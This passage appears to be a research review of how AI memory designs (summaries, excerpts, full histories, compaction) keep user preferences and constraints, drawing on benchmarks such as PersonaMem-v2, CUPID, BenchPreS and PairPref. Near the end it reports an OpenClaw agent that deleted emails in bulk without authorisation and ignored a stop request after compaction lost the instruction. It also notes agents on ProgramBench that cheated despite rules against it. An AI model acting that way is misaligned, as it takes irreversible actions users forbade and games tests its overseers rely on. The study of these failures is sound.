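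The shortened texts were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 characters, about 1% or 5% of the history. The excerpts were the sentences closest in meaning to the request, and GPT-5.6-terra wrote the main set of summaries from the entire history. Hayashi and Shin also tested slices, which are the first or last part of the history. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| What the reader received | Average characters | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
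|---|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| First part of the history | 7,473 | 30.0 | 31.1 |
| Summary, 2,000 limit | 2,113 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| Excerpts, 2,000 limit | 1,893 | 37.2 | 46.7 |
| Summary, 8,000 limit | 8,649 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Excerpts, 8,000 limit | 7,331 | 40.6 | 54.4 |
| Full history | 156,594 | 43.3 | 54.4 |
| Evidence only | 1,780 | 58.9 | 70.0 |

The longer summary recovered all of the history's benefit for GPT-5.6-terra and 87% of it for Claude, using about a twentieth of the text. It also beat a slice of the history of similar length by 13 and 19 points, so some of the benefit came from the summariser's work and not just from having 8,000 characters about the user.

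The longer summary and the full history are only loosely a "tie", because the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from −7.8 to +7.8 points for GPT-5.6-terra and from −13.3 to +3.9 for Claude. The Claude result is consistent with a real loss of ten points from using the longer summary. The shorter summary did clearly worse than the full history with Claude, by 12.8 points.

Both readers scored 15.6 points higher with the evidence alone than with the full history. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap of 26 to 29 points for three readers tested on 934 PersonaMem-v2 questions with the longer histories. Those readers scored between 30% and 45% with the full history and between 59% and 73% with the evidence. The irrelevant coding and maths dialogues might explain the larger gap, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy when they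 removed these dialogues, so other differences between the studies may matter more.

Even when given the evidence, Hayashi and Shin's readers got 41% and 30% of the questions wrong. Some of these errors may reflect caution. He et al. found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of one of these readers, often chooses a generic reply over an almost identical personalised one, and seems to avoid relying on stereotypes or on health and private information. A PersonaMem-v2 score therefore depends on both whether the reader can identify the preference and whether it will use it when answering.

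### Gains on typical preferences, losses on atypical ones

The totals are similar only because large gains and losses cancel out. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for GPT-5.6-terra, then for Claude Opus 5.5. The excerpts and summaries are those limited to 8,000 characters.

| Type of preference | No information | Evidence only | Full history | Excerpts | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
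| Typical | 16.7 / 16.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 46.7 / 53.3 | 53.3 / 56.7 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| Atypical | 3.3 / 3.3 | 60.0 / 70.0 | 46.7 / 56.7 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 36.7 / 33.3 |
| Neutral | 6.7 / 10.0 | 66.7 / 80.0 | 26.7 / 40.0 | 33.3 / 46.7 | 40.0 / 60.0 |
| Therapy | 33.3 / 33.3 | 46.7 / 60.0 | 46.7 / 50.0 | 30.0 / 56.7 | 56.7 / 56.7 |
| Health | 13.3 / 10.0 | 36.7 / 50.0 | 20.0 / 36.7 | 20.0 / 43.3 | 20.0 / 26.7 |
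| Asked to forget | 46.7 / 56.7 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 73.3 / 90.0 | 56.7 / 73.3 | 40.0 / 56.7 |

GPT-5.6-terra gave the same number of correct answers with the summary as with the full history. The summary led to 13 more correct answers on typical, neutral and therapy preferences, and 13 fewer on atypical preferences and requests to forget. Which of the two leads to more accurate answers therefore depends heavily on what users ask, which a designer couldn't tell from the totals alone.

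Part of the summary's lead on typical preferences might come from stereotyping. The summariser had to include a section on the user's background, such as their occupation and family, and a reader can often guess a typical preference from that even if the summary never mentions it. The same guess is wrong for an atypical preference, almost by definition. But stereotyping can't be the whole explanation, because the summary also did better than the full history on neutral preferences. Hayashi and Shin did not report how often a summary contained the relevant preference, which would help settle the question.

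The skincare remark that one summary left out in favour of art was an atypical preference of this kind. The user asks how to treat early signs of ageing, such as fine lines and uneven skin tone. The right reply recommends glycolic acid, a peptide moisturiser and daily sunscreen, because this user prefers modern synthetic products to Ayurvedic remedies. The user expresses that preference while describing putting on a serum, saying they are drawn to modern formulations "despite the pull of heritage remedies and nostalgia". The excerpts included those sentences, and both readers chose correctly with them and incorrectly with the summary.

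The summariser's choice was understandable, since the user talked a lot about art and very little about skincare. This example also favours retrieval, because the request and the evidence are both about skin. Across all 180 questions, the 8,000-character excerpts included at least one sentence of the evidence only 61% of the time.

On preferences that the user had asked the assistant to forget, the summary was no better than having no information, and with GPT-5.6-terra it was slightly worse. The no-information scores are probably so high here because a reader that knows nothing about the user can't use a forgotten preference. Hayashi and Shin suggest that a shortened text may keep the preference and drop the request to forget it, while the full history contains both, but they didn't test this. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this suggestion. On questions of this type, accuracy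 was 11.8% with Mem0's notes and 78.1% with their own system, which stores each request to forget and shows it to the reader. Their system also gives the reader rules for handling these requests, so storing them may not explain the whole difference.

### How far to trust the breakdown

Each type has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. On atypical preferences, the summary led to three fewer correct answers than the full history with GPT-5.6-terra and seven fewer with Claude. If the two texts gave different results only on those questions, a split that one-sided would occur by chance 25% of the time for three questions and about 1.6% of the time for seven. The evidence is weaker if the summary also led to correct answers on some questions where the history did not. The evidence is stronger for requests to forget, where the summary led to ten fewer correct answers with each model.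 Even if that difference came from 15 questions answered correctly only with the history and 5 answered correctly only with the summary, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

The two readers answered the same questions from the same summaries, so they are not independent tests. Hayashi and Shin looked at the breakdown only after seeing the main results, and they call it exploratory. With six types and two readers, some large differences would appear by chance. Hayashi and Shin also ran each condition only once, so their intervals leave out variation between runs. In Chanhnourack's audit, two runs of the same system on 500 questions differed by four correct answers.

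Other evidence suggests that readers fall back on what is typical, which is one reason to take the atypical result seriously. Jiang and colleagues gave several OpenAI models the full histories, and average accuracy was 48.9% on typical preferences but 33.0% on atypical ones. In a test from *Know It, Act on It* (2026) that asks directly what a user likes, GPT-4o-mini could guess only 1.2% of atypical preferences without any memory of the user. If the summary omits an atypical preference, the reader has almost no chance of recovering it. However, Hayashi and Shin's newer readers did about as well on atypical preferences as on typical ones when they had the full history, so this weakness may be shrinking when the evidence is available.

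The users in PersonaMem-v2 are simulated, and the data is unusually neat because each preference has its own short conversation. This makes an evidence-only condition possible. The invented analyst's preference for long answers on statistics, by contrast, has to be inferred from eight requests, because no single passage reveals it. A summary might do better on preferences like that, which require combining evidence, but PersonaMem-v2 does little to test this.

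The comparison between excerpts and summaries is also uneven because the system picked the excerpts after seeing the request, whereas the summariser wrote without seeing it. Lu and colleagues point out that, at a fixed length, seeing the request cannot make the best possible text worse, since the writer can ignore it. The advantage can be large. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten paragraphs to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences needed for one known question. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than after deleting sentences at random, but accuracy on other questions about the same paragraphs was no higher. Asking the model which facts a reader was likely to ask about later, roughly the summariser's task, did not help either.

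Most deployed summarisers don't see the request either, so Hayashi and Shin's comparison is fair for someone choosing between two working systems. But it can't show that a user's original words are better than a description of them. To separate the effect of the original wording from the effect of seeing the request, an experimenter would need a summary written with the request in view, and perhaps excerpts chosen without it. The summary's deficit against the full history doesn't have this problem, because no search step picked out the relevant sentences for the reader.

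### Errors that spoil the comparison

In an appendix, Hayashi and Shin describe several mistakes they made in earlier experiments. They had an LLM write questions from the PersonaMem-v2 conversations, but GPT-5.6-terra answered 50.5% of a set of 200 correctly without any history. In a second set, based on descriptions of Japanese personas, the readers answered more than 80% of the non-numerical questions correctly without seeing the descriptions. A text about the user can hardly raise a score like that, so a poor summary and a good one get similar scores.

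They had also averaged results across summaries and slices of different lengths. When they kept only the results at matched lengths, they found no support for their earlier idea that summaries are especially bad at preserving numbers. The scoring was also flawed, because a short output limit and a lenient parser could turn some of Claude Haiku 4.5's truncated answers into errors.

Many memory systems let the designer set how many items to retrieve, but this doesn't control the length of the retrieved text, because an item can be one sentence or a whole session. When He et al. raised the number from 5 to 15 for one system, A-Mem, its accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 73% to 84%, so a comparison at the default setting would have badly underrated it. Even in Hayashi and Shin's main experiment, the longer summaries were on average 18% longer than the excerpts.

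Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, controlled both length and search. They tested GPT-4o-mini on MEME, a benchmark about facts that change and depend on one another, and gave it at most 5,000 tokens per question. For each memory system, they used the known answers to select the most useful stored text, so a bad search couldn't explain a low score. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.6% with the original evidence, 57.5% with text from the best memory system, MemMachine, and 32.3% with Mem0's notes. It also scored 57.5% with unaltered text that had been stored in short pieces. About four points of each gap may therefore come from how they selected and arranged the text, so only the larger gaps are good evidence that rewriting lost information.

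Without the 5,000-token limit, MemMachine's average text grew to about 29,500 tokens and accuracy fell to 54.0%. The drop is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that longer text doesn't always improve accuracy.

A weak summariser can make summaries in general look bad. Hayashi and Shin repeated the test with summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and at the 8,000-character limit the two readers scored 11.7 and 10.0 points lower than with GPT-5.6-terra's summaries. Length may explain part of the gap, since Haiku's summaries averaged only 4,205 characters, less than half the length of the others. At the 2,000-character limit, where the lengths were closer, the difference was only one to two points. Haiku's choice of what to include was probably also at fault, because its 4,205-character summaries did no better than its 1,794-character ones, and slightly worse with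 GPT-5.6-terra as reader.

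## Preferences that hold only in some situations

A summariser can record what a user wants but still misrepresent the preference by leaving out when it applies. The invented analyst, for example, wanted long answers only on statistics. A summariser that goes by the majority of requests will write "prefers short answers". One that tries to account for all 60 requests may write "usually prefers short answers but sometimes wants detail". Both descriptions are true but misleading, because they omit the link to statistics.

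"Sometimes wants detail" doesn't specify which requests need detail, though it looks safer than a line that is wrong on every statistics request. Unless the reader guesses the condition, the best it can do is give every request the same 13% chance (8 in 60) of needing a long answer. Its average loss is then 0.39 nats, whereas a reader that knew the full rule would have no loss. A reader that acts on the line by answering a random 13% of requests at length picks the right length 77% of the time, compared with 87% if it always answered briefly. It might instead write medium-length answers to everything, or make up a condition, such as giving more detail whenever a question looks hard.

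### Conditional preferences as tables

Formal models of conditional preferences are older than LLMs. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) describes a compact way for people to state preferences to software that configures products or lays out documents. A CP-net (conditional preference network) treats each feature of an outcome as a variable. For each variable, the user names its parents, which are the other variables that can change which of its values the user prefers. The user then ranks the variable's values for every combination of the parents' values.

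In one example, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Soup is called the "parent" of wine because the wine preference depends on the soup. The summary "likes both red and white" would be true, but a waiter couldn't use it to choose a wine for this diner.

Each ranking holds *ceteris paribus*, or all else being equal. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two lengths of answer, $z$ the subject of the request, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ any two settings of everything else, such as spelling or choice of chart. If $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as", then length is conditionally preferentially independent of everything else, given the subject, when

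$$x_1 y_1 z \succeq x_2 y_1 z \iff x_1 y_2 z \succeq x_2 y_2 z$$

for all such values. In other words, once we know the subject, nothing else affects which length the analyst prefers. A table with one row per kind of subject then covers every case:

| Subject of the request | Preferred length |
|---|---|
| Statistics | long ≻ short |
| Anything else | short ≻ long |

The summary "Prefers short answers" gives only the preference in the bottom row of this table, without the situation it applies to. "Sometimes wants detail" covers both preferences in the right-hand column but leaves out the situations in the left-hand column.

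Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table. Suppose the preferred length also depends on whether the answer is for the analyst or a client, and on whether there is a deadline that day. Three conditions need 8 rows, and $k$ conditions need $2^k$. Six conditions need 64 rows, so the analyst's 60 requests could not provide even one example for each.

A CP-net stays small if each preference depends on only a few things. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, but if each variable depends on at most one other, the tables need no more than 20 rows in total. A written summary can be even shorter, because "short, except on statistics" covers any number of rows that share the default. Its length depends on how many exceptions the user has, and most users probably have far fewer exceptions than there are possible situations.

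Stating exceptions one at a time doesn't work when conditions interact. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a red shirt if their jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt if they differ. Neither the jacket's colour nor the trousers' colour determines the shirt on its own, so a summary of this person's taste has to include both.

Users of a CP-net state which variables each preference depends on, but a summariser has to infer the condition from what the user did, and the record may fit several. If the analyst's 8 statistics requests all began with "why", then "long answers on statistics" and "long answers to why-questions" fit equally well. A reader with the raw history can consider both when the next request arrives. A summariser usually picks one beforehand, and a reader with only the summary can't tell that the history also fit the other.

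### What CUPID found

CUPID tests whether models can infer conditional preferences from past conversations. It contains 756 histories, three for each of 252 simulated users. Each history has eight past sessions, about 8,200 tokens in total, followed by a new request. The request mentions the context factor that triggers the preference, but not the preference itself.

One simulated user, a chemistry teacher, wants slides for the regular class built around demonstrations and animations, with the text hidden in notes. For the advanced class, the teacher wants full written explanations and only small diagrams. The simulated user never states such preferences outright, but criticises the assistant's drafts until one meets every requirement. Kim and colleagues chose a fairly weak model as the assistant so that the user would have to give more feedback.

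The histories come in three types, with 252 of each:

- In consistent histories, two past sessions share the new request's context factor and preference, and the other six are about other things.
- Contrastive histories also include two sessions with a similar factor but the opposite preference, like the teacher's other class.
- In changing histories, the user once held the opposite preference under the same factor.

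The model has to describe the relevant preference in one sentence of at most 30 words. GPT-4o then splits both this sentence and the true preference into separate requirements. It compares each requirement with the other text and gives 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Precision $P$ is the average score of the requirements that the model inferred, and recall $R$ is the average score of the true ones. F1 combines them:

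$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the true preference has three requirements and the model lists four, two of which are right, precision is 50%, recall is 67% and F1 is 57%. A model can't get a high F1 by listing everything the user has ever asked for, because its precision would be low.

Kim and colleagues gave ten models the full sessions. They also had each model summarise the sessions, without access to the new request, and then infer the preference from its own summaries. In a third condition, the models received only the sessions that shared the current preference, which is close to an evidence-only reference. The table gives F1 scores for six of the models, with full sessions before the slash and summaries after it.

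| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | All histories | All, relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 / 53.3 | 54.1 / 52.6 | 54.5 / 54.0 | 55.8 / 53.3 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 / 49.4 | 48.5 / 48.3 | 47.4 / 46.3 | 49.3 / 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 / 45.0 | 46.4 / 41.9 | 52.9 / 52.5 | 49.2 / 46.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 / 44.7 | 38.3 / 44.3 | 48.4 / 48.6 | 43.0 / 45.9 | 65.8 |
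| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 / 44.4 | 33.2 / 41.2 | 43.8 / 43.2 | 36.2 / 43.0 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 / 40.9 | 24.7 / 38.0 | 37.4 / 46.6 | 28.6 / 41.8 | 52.5 |

With full sessions, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a recall of 64.6% and a precision of only 49.1%, so about half of what it inferred was not part of the preference.

Averaged over all ten models, summaries added 4.2 points on contrastive histories and 3.8 on consistent ones, though one would expect them to do worse on contrastive histories, where the reader must know which preference belongs to which situation. Summaries raised Mistral 7B's contrastive score by 13.3 points and GPT-4o's by 6.0. They lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.5, which could easily be chance with 252 histories. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the clearest loss on contrastive histories, at 4.5 points, but it also lost 3.3 on consistent ones.

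The likely explanation is how Kim and colleagues asked for the summaries. Their prompt has the model write two lists for each session, one describing the user's situation and one describing the preferences they expressed there. Eight sessions produce eight pairs of lists, so the teacher's preferences for each class are kept separate. Most of the summaries in earlier sections merge everything into one profile, where a line such as "likes slides that balance visuals and text" would be wrong for both classes.

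The risk to conditional preferences seems to come from merging sessions rather than summarising them. CUPID can't show how large that risk is, because Kim and colleagues didn't test a merged profile. Their summaries were also easier to use because the new request names the context factor, so the reader can look for the same name in the summaries. Other requests may not name it. For example, an analyst who wants to know why two tests disagree may never use the word "statistics".

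Finding the right sessions mattered more than the form of the text. Giving models only the relevant sessions raised F1 by about 18 to 30 points, depending on the model, while summaries raised it by at most 13. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% described a preference from the wrong context. For Llama 3.1 405B, 40% of the errors were of this kind, and another 50% came from guessing from the request alone.

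Summaries did little to stop models from using preferences from the wrong context. For most models, they raised recall more than precision. GPT-4o's recall, for example, rose from 52.1% to 58.5%, while its precision rose from 36.6% to 37.7%. Summaries apparently helped models work out what a user had wanted in each session, which is hard when the user only hints at it, but didn't help them decide which session's preferences to apply.

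Kim and colleagues also had the models write full responses, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10 for how well they satisfied the true preference. On contrastive histories, summaries improved this score for eight of the ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 6.50 to 7.32. When the models were given the true preference, all but Mistral 7B scored above 8.6, so they could follow a preference once they knew that it applied.

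### Preferences applied where they don't belong

The newest model in CUPID dates from February 2025, and more recent tests suggest that models find it harder to withhold a preference than to follow one. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a stored profile of about 152 facts, including five preferences about how to write: a role, a style, a tone, a kind of marker such as emojis, and a nickname. The model then had to write to someone in a formal setting, such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. A preference for bold formatting might be fine to follow in such a letter, but a preference for jokes is not.

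Combining 10 profiles, 39 recipient-task pairs, and 5 preferences gives 1,950 cases. Human annotators labelled whether each preference belonged in each letter, and Yoon and colleagues kept only cases where the answer was clear. They report the appropriate application rate, which is the share of suitable preferences that the model used, and the misapplication rate, which is the share of unsuitable ones that it used. These correspond to $h$ and $m$ in the break-even rule for exceptions.

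The table shows both rates for four models, first with a standard memory prompt and then with an added instruction to use only the preferences that suit the task.

| Model | Misapplied | Rightly applied | Misapplied, with instruction | Rightly applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
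| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

In a study by Yoon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used preferences almost as often where they didn't belong as where they did. One model wrote to a tenant-screening company about someone's rental history in the style of a comedian, and another set out a legal dispute as a school newsletter. Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so the problem wasn't forgetting or failing to find them. Turning on step-by-step reasoning didn't help, because in the two model families where the researchers tried it, models used preferences more often both where they belonged and where they didn't.

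The added instruction reduced Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication of preferences by 74 points and its appropriate use of them by 4 points. By the break-even rule, if all errors are equally bad, storing a preference without its condition is worthwhile for this model only if the preference suits at least about half of all requests. The instruction lowers that threshold to 13%.

That fix may work only when the situation is as obvious as a letter to a tax official. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on subtler cases. Each of its 1,227 pairs places the same stored preference and request in two situations. The preference should guide the answer in only one of them, and the model has to work out which one from the circumstances.

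One pair is about a user who accepts only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to buy at a market stall. In one version the user can afford a hand-poured cup, and in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the correct reply in both versions when it had four to choose from. When it had to write its own answer in the second version, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

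This was typical. Claude Opus 5 got both situations right in 66.4% of pairs when choosing among replies, but in 9.3% when writing its own answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 57.9% and 17.9%. Across all eight models, written answers were right in both situations in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and relied on the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0%. Lu, Wu and Zhang also looked only at pairs where the same model had chosen the right replies, which showed that it could tell the two situations apart. The preference was just as prominent in the written answers for those pairs.

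These figures may make the models look worse than they are. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice to skip the urn, and the scoring also counts an answer as using the preference even if it does so only implicitly. Lu, Wu and Zhang left out answers that covered both possibilities ("X if you're alone, Y if you have company"), which a user might find helpful. But a stricter prompt helped only somewhat. GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with both answers right rose to 26.8%, and it still used the preference in both situations 54% of the time.

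Both benchmarks show how readers treat a line like "drinks only hand-poured coffee" that doesn't say when it applies, but neither compares a summary with raw history. Raw history might do better if it includes occasions when the user accepted something else, or serious letters written by someone who likes emojis. DeepSeek-R1's errors on CUPID suggest it might also do worse, because it contains many more preferences from other situations.

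### Choosing preferences for each request

A system can also keep its list of preferences and show the reader only the ones that matter for the current request. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), Su, Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of this. They used 66,018 examples of personalised tasks to derive 13 general factors, such as whether an explanation fits what the user already knows or whether a reply respects their practical constraints. The list is the same for everyone, and the reader receives the factors along with retrieved excerpts that give details about the particular user.

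The static version gives the reader all 13 factors every time, while the dynamic version selects a subset for each request. If the model's probabilities are available, the system removes one factor at a time and measures how much less likely the model's draft answer becomes. It repeats this measurement for the model's judgement of which factors are relevant, then keeps the factors whose removal makes the most difference. For other models, the system uses a prompt to select the factors.

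On LaMP-QA, a benchmark of personal questions with scores between 0 and 1, the dynamic version did better with all four models:

| Reader | Excerpts only | All 13 factors | Selected factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.650 | 0.742 | 0.758 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.575 | 0.591 | 0.614 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.442 |

Selecting factors raised scores by between 0.009 and 0.023. To check whether the shorter prompt alone explained this gain, Su and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same number of factors chosen at random. It averaged 0.428, slightly below its score with the whole list, so the gain depended on which factors were selected.

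This evidence about summaries is only indirect, because the 13 considerations apply to everyone and don't describe one user. It may understate how much it helps to select the relevant preferences when they hold only in some situations. Including an irrelevant factor such as "fit the user's knowledge" does little harm, but the teacher's wish for animations is wrong for the advanced class.

Selecting preferences by topic also has a limit. In PairPref, a filter that checked whether the preference was relevant to the situation and the request kept it on both sides of 98.6% of pairs. The coffee preference is relevant to a question about coffee whether or not the user can afford to follow it.

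A strict filter can also remove helpful information. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stored note about one part of a user's life affected an answer about another. With a plain list of notes, this happened in 56.2% of cases on average. When the system included only notes whose embeddings were close enough to the request's, the rate fell to 24.4%, but the share of cases where the model failed to make good use of a helpful note rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

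A milder change was to keep every note and its wording but group the notes under headings such as health, finance and family. When the system could add new headings as needed, unwanted influence fell by 8.8 points on average across seven models, and failures to use helpful notes also fell slightly, to 20.7%. Hannoon and colleagues found that headings work less well when a note belongs under several of them. A heading is a crude condition because it gives the area of life a preference comes from, not the situation that triggers it. Even so, headings reduced misuse, which is a good reason to include the triggering situation in the line that records the preference.

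### Writing a line that keeps its condition

The CUPID prompt is a sensible starting point. The summariser first records the situation and the preference for each session. It then merges two sessions only if the user wanted the same thing in both, and describes the situation by what they have in common. If two sessions conflict, it keeps them separate and looks for a difference that would explain the conflict. For the analyst, this gives 52 requests with little in common and 8 that share a subject, so the summariser writes "Brief answers by default; full working for statistics."

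A summary should state a default preference and its exception in the same sentence. If they are on separate lines, a later update may shorten the summary by cutting the exception because it applies less often, and the default would then wrongly appear to apply in every situation. A reader that receives only some of the lines could also get the default without the exception.

The reader should be able to recognise the condition in a new request. "Full working for complex tasks" leaves the reader to judge what counts as complex, and the analyst may have wanted short answers to many complex questions about code. "Full working for statistics (significance tests, confidence intervals, regression)" is easier to apply, and it also covers requests that never use the word "statistics". The examples should come from the record, because adding "and other mathematics" would widen the exception without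 evidence.

If there is room, the line can include how often the pattern held, such as "all 8 statistics requests, none of the other 52". The reader can then trust the rule more than one based on a single remark, and the summariser can compare new sessions with those counts. If the condition is a guess, the line should give the alternative, as in "full working for statistics, or possibly for any why-question".

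A request that only appears to meet the condition, such as one to rename a column called `p_value`, can test the result. The request contains a statistical term, but the analyst would want a one-line answer. If the reader responds with a page on significance testing, the condition needs narrower wording, perhaps "when the question is about a statistical method".

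## Constraints mentioned once but costly to break

The analyst said never to put client names in files only once, in a single sentence across 60 requests. Suppose that instruction matters for one future request in a hundred. If all errors count the same, a summariser with little room is right to leave it out in favour of a line that helps with two. Telling the summariser to keep "the most important points" doesn't fix this, because that prompt doesn't specify how much harm breaking each rule would do. The summariser still has to judge importance from the record, where whatever the user says often or discusses at length stands out.

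Some evidence on this comes from compaction, in which a conversation nearing the limit of what a model can read is replaced with a summary mid-session. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into the first user message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long. The compacted versions kept 17% of the constraints on average, but GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

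Repeating a constraint made it more likely to survive summarisation, up to about 30 repetitions. Constraints near the end of the conversation also usually survived more often, perhaps because they were closer to the instruction to summarise. Emphasis helped too. With one summariser, putting "This is an important constraint:" before the constraint raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest instead that the summariser keeps whatever the model needs to continue the task. They extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and checked which ones were in the next summary. The summaries had lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can continue a task without knowing which files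 it must not touch, but it may then do the task incorrectly. If this explanation is right, a summary may drop even a rule that the user repeats every week.

Both explanations predict that the client-name rule will disappear, and explicitly asking for constraints only partly helps. Salle and colleagues' prompt already asked for constraints "that should persist". In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73. The losses built up because each summary drew on the one before. Across the models, about 0.9 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

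### What average accuracy misses

A benchmark score can stay level while this happens. Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction started. At the earliest setting, GPT-5.4 summarised its context at least 15 times per run on average, compared with about once or twice at the latest. Its ProgramBench scores barely changed, and neither did Claude Opus 4.6's. Those scores are the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, so they don't measure whether the agent still knew the rules. The agent could also recover most of what it had lost by rereading its own files, but the rules weren't in any file.

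Adding questions about rare constraints to a test doesn't help much if the result is still a single average. Suppose 5 of 500 questions depend on such a constraint and the reader gets 80% right overall. Failing all 5 lowers its score by one point, while the standard error of the score is 1.8 points. A designer comparing two summarisers by their averages couldn't tell which had dropped the constraint.

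### Adding cost to the break-even rule

The break-even rule for exceptions treats all errors as equal. To drop that assumption, let $C$ be the cost of breaking the constraint, measured in ordinary errors, such as a long answer where a short one would do. A reader whose summary omits the constraint breaks it whenever it applies, so its expected cost per request is

$$L_{\text{summary}} = qC.$$

With the raw history, the reader follows the constraint at hit rate $h$ but also misapplies it to a share $m$ of the other requests:

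$$L_{\text{history}} = q(1-h)C + (1-q)m.$$

The history is the cheaper choice when

$$qhC > (1-q)m.$$

Suppose a constraint matters for 1% of requests and $h = 0.6$. If $C = 1$, the history does better than the summary only when $m$ is below 0.6%. Raising $C$ to 50 raises that limit to about 30%.

Few designers could say whether leaking a client name is 50 or 500 times as bad as writing a needless paragraph, but they can more easily judge whether $C$ is large enough to make the history the better choice. At $m = 5\%$, $C$ has to be above about 8, and most people would agree that a breach of contract is worse than eight long-winded answers. This calculation assumes that each misapplication does as much harm as one ordinary error. If the assistant strips the names from a file that has to contain them, the harm may be greater, and the right side of the rule then needs its own multiplier.

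In 1,000 requests, the constraint comes up 10 times. The reader with the summary breaks it all 10 times and the reader with the history breaks it 4 times, so the history isn't safe even though it is better by this rule.

Nor does a high cost always favour raw history. Against a summary that states the constraint, with hit rate $h_S$ and misapplication rate $m_S$, the history wins when

$$q(h - h_S)C > (1-q)(m - m_S).$$

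If $h_S = 0.9$ and $h = 0.6$, the left side is negative, and a larger $C$ only strengthens the case for the summary. When breaking a constraint has serious consequences, the best text is the one that gets the reader to follow it most often, which may or may not be the user's original words.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's accounts, to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She had told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue explains that the inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her original instruction. The same workflow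 had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

That is Yue's own explanation. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction.

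Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by building a similar task with the open model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The user asks the agent to suggest which emails to delete and tells it not to act yet. Once the session passes 100,000 tokens, the system compacts it, and the user sends a message such as "continue" that doesn't authorise anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

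The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. The agent therefore deleted emails in 37% of the sessions without the instruction and 8% of the sessions with it. (The sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the last message, so they aren't fully independent.) This is good evidence that losing the instruction matters. However, the cost rule above penalizes summaries a little too much, since an agent without the instruction still deleted no emails 63% of the time.

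An agent can break a constraint that is still in its prompt. Even when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. Salle and colleagues saw something similar on ProgramBench, where the agents that cheated began before the first summary, while the rules were still in their context.

### Stated rules and demonstrated procedures

The inbox experiment compares a conversation with a summary of it. Designers also have to choose a form of memory, and *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, the source of the rate-limiting and `eval()` scenarios, compares four. As in those scenarios, none of its test requests mentions the rule or pattern that the work depends on.

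Liu and colleagues built five such probes, with 20 scenarios each. In two of them, the user mentions a rule once, as an aside in one of ten sessions, about something to do or something to avoid. A third probe reuses the first set of rules but continues for five turns with a simulated user, then checks whether the assistant's work still follows the rule. In the last two, the user never states a rule. The history contains six pieces of code written in the same style, or four incidents handled with the same steps, and the assistant has to continue the pattern.

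The four memory designs work as follows:

- Mem0 stores extracted notes.
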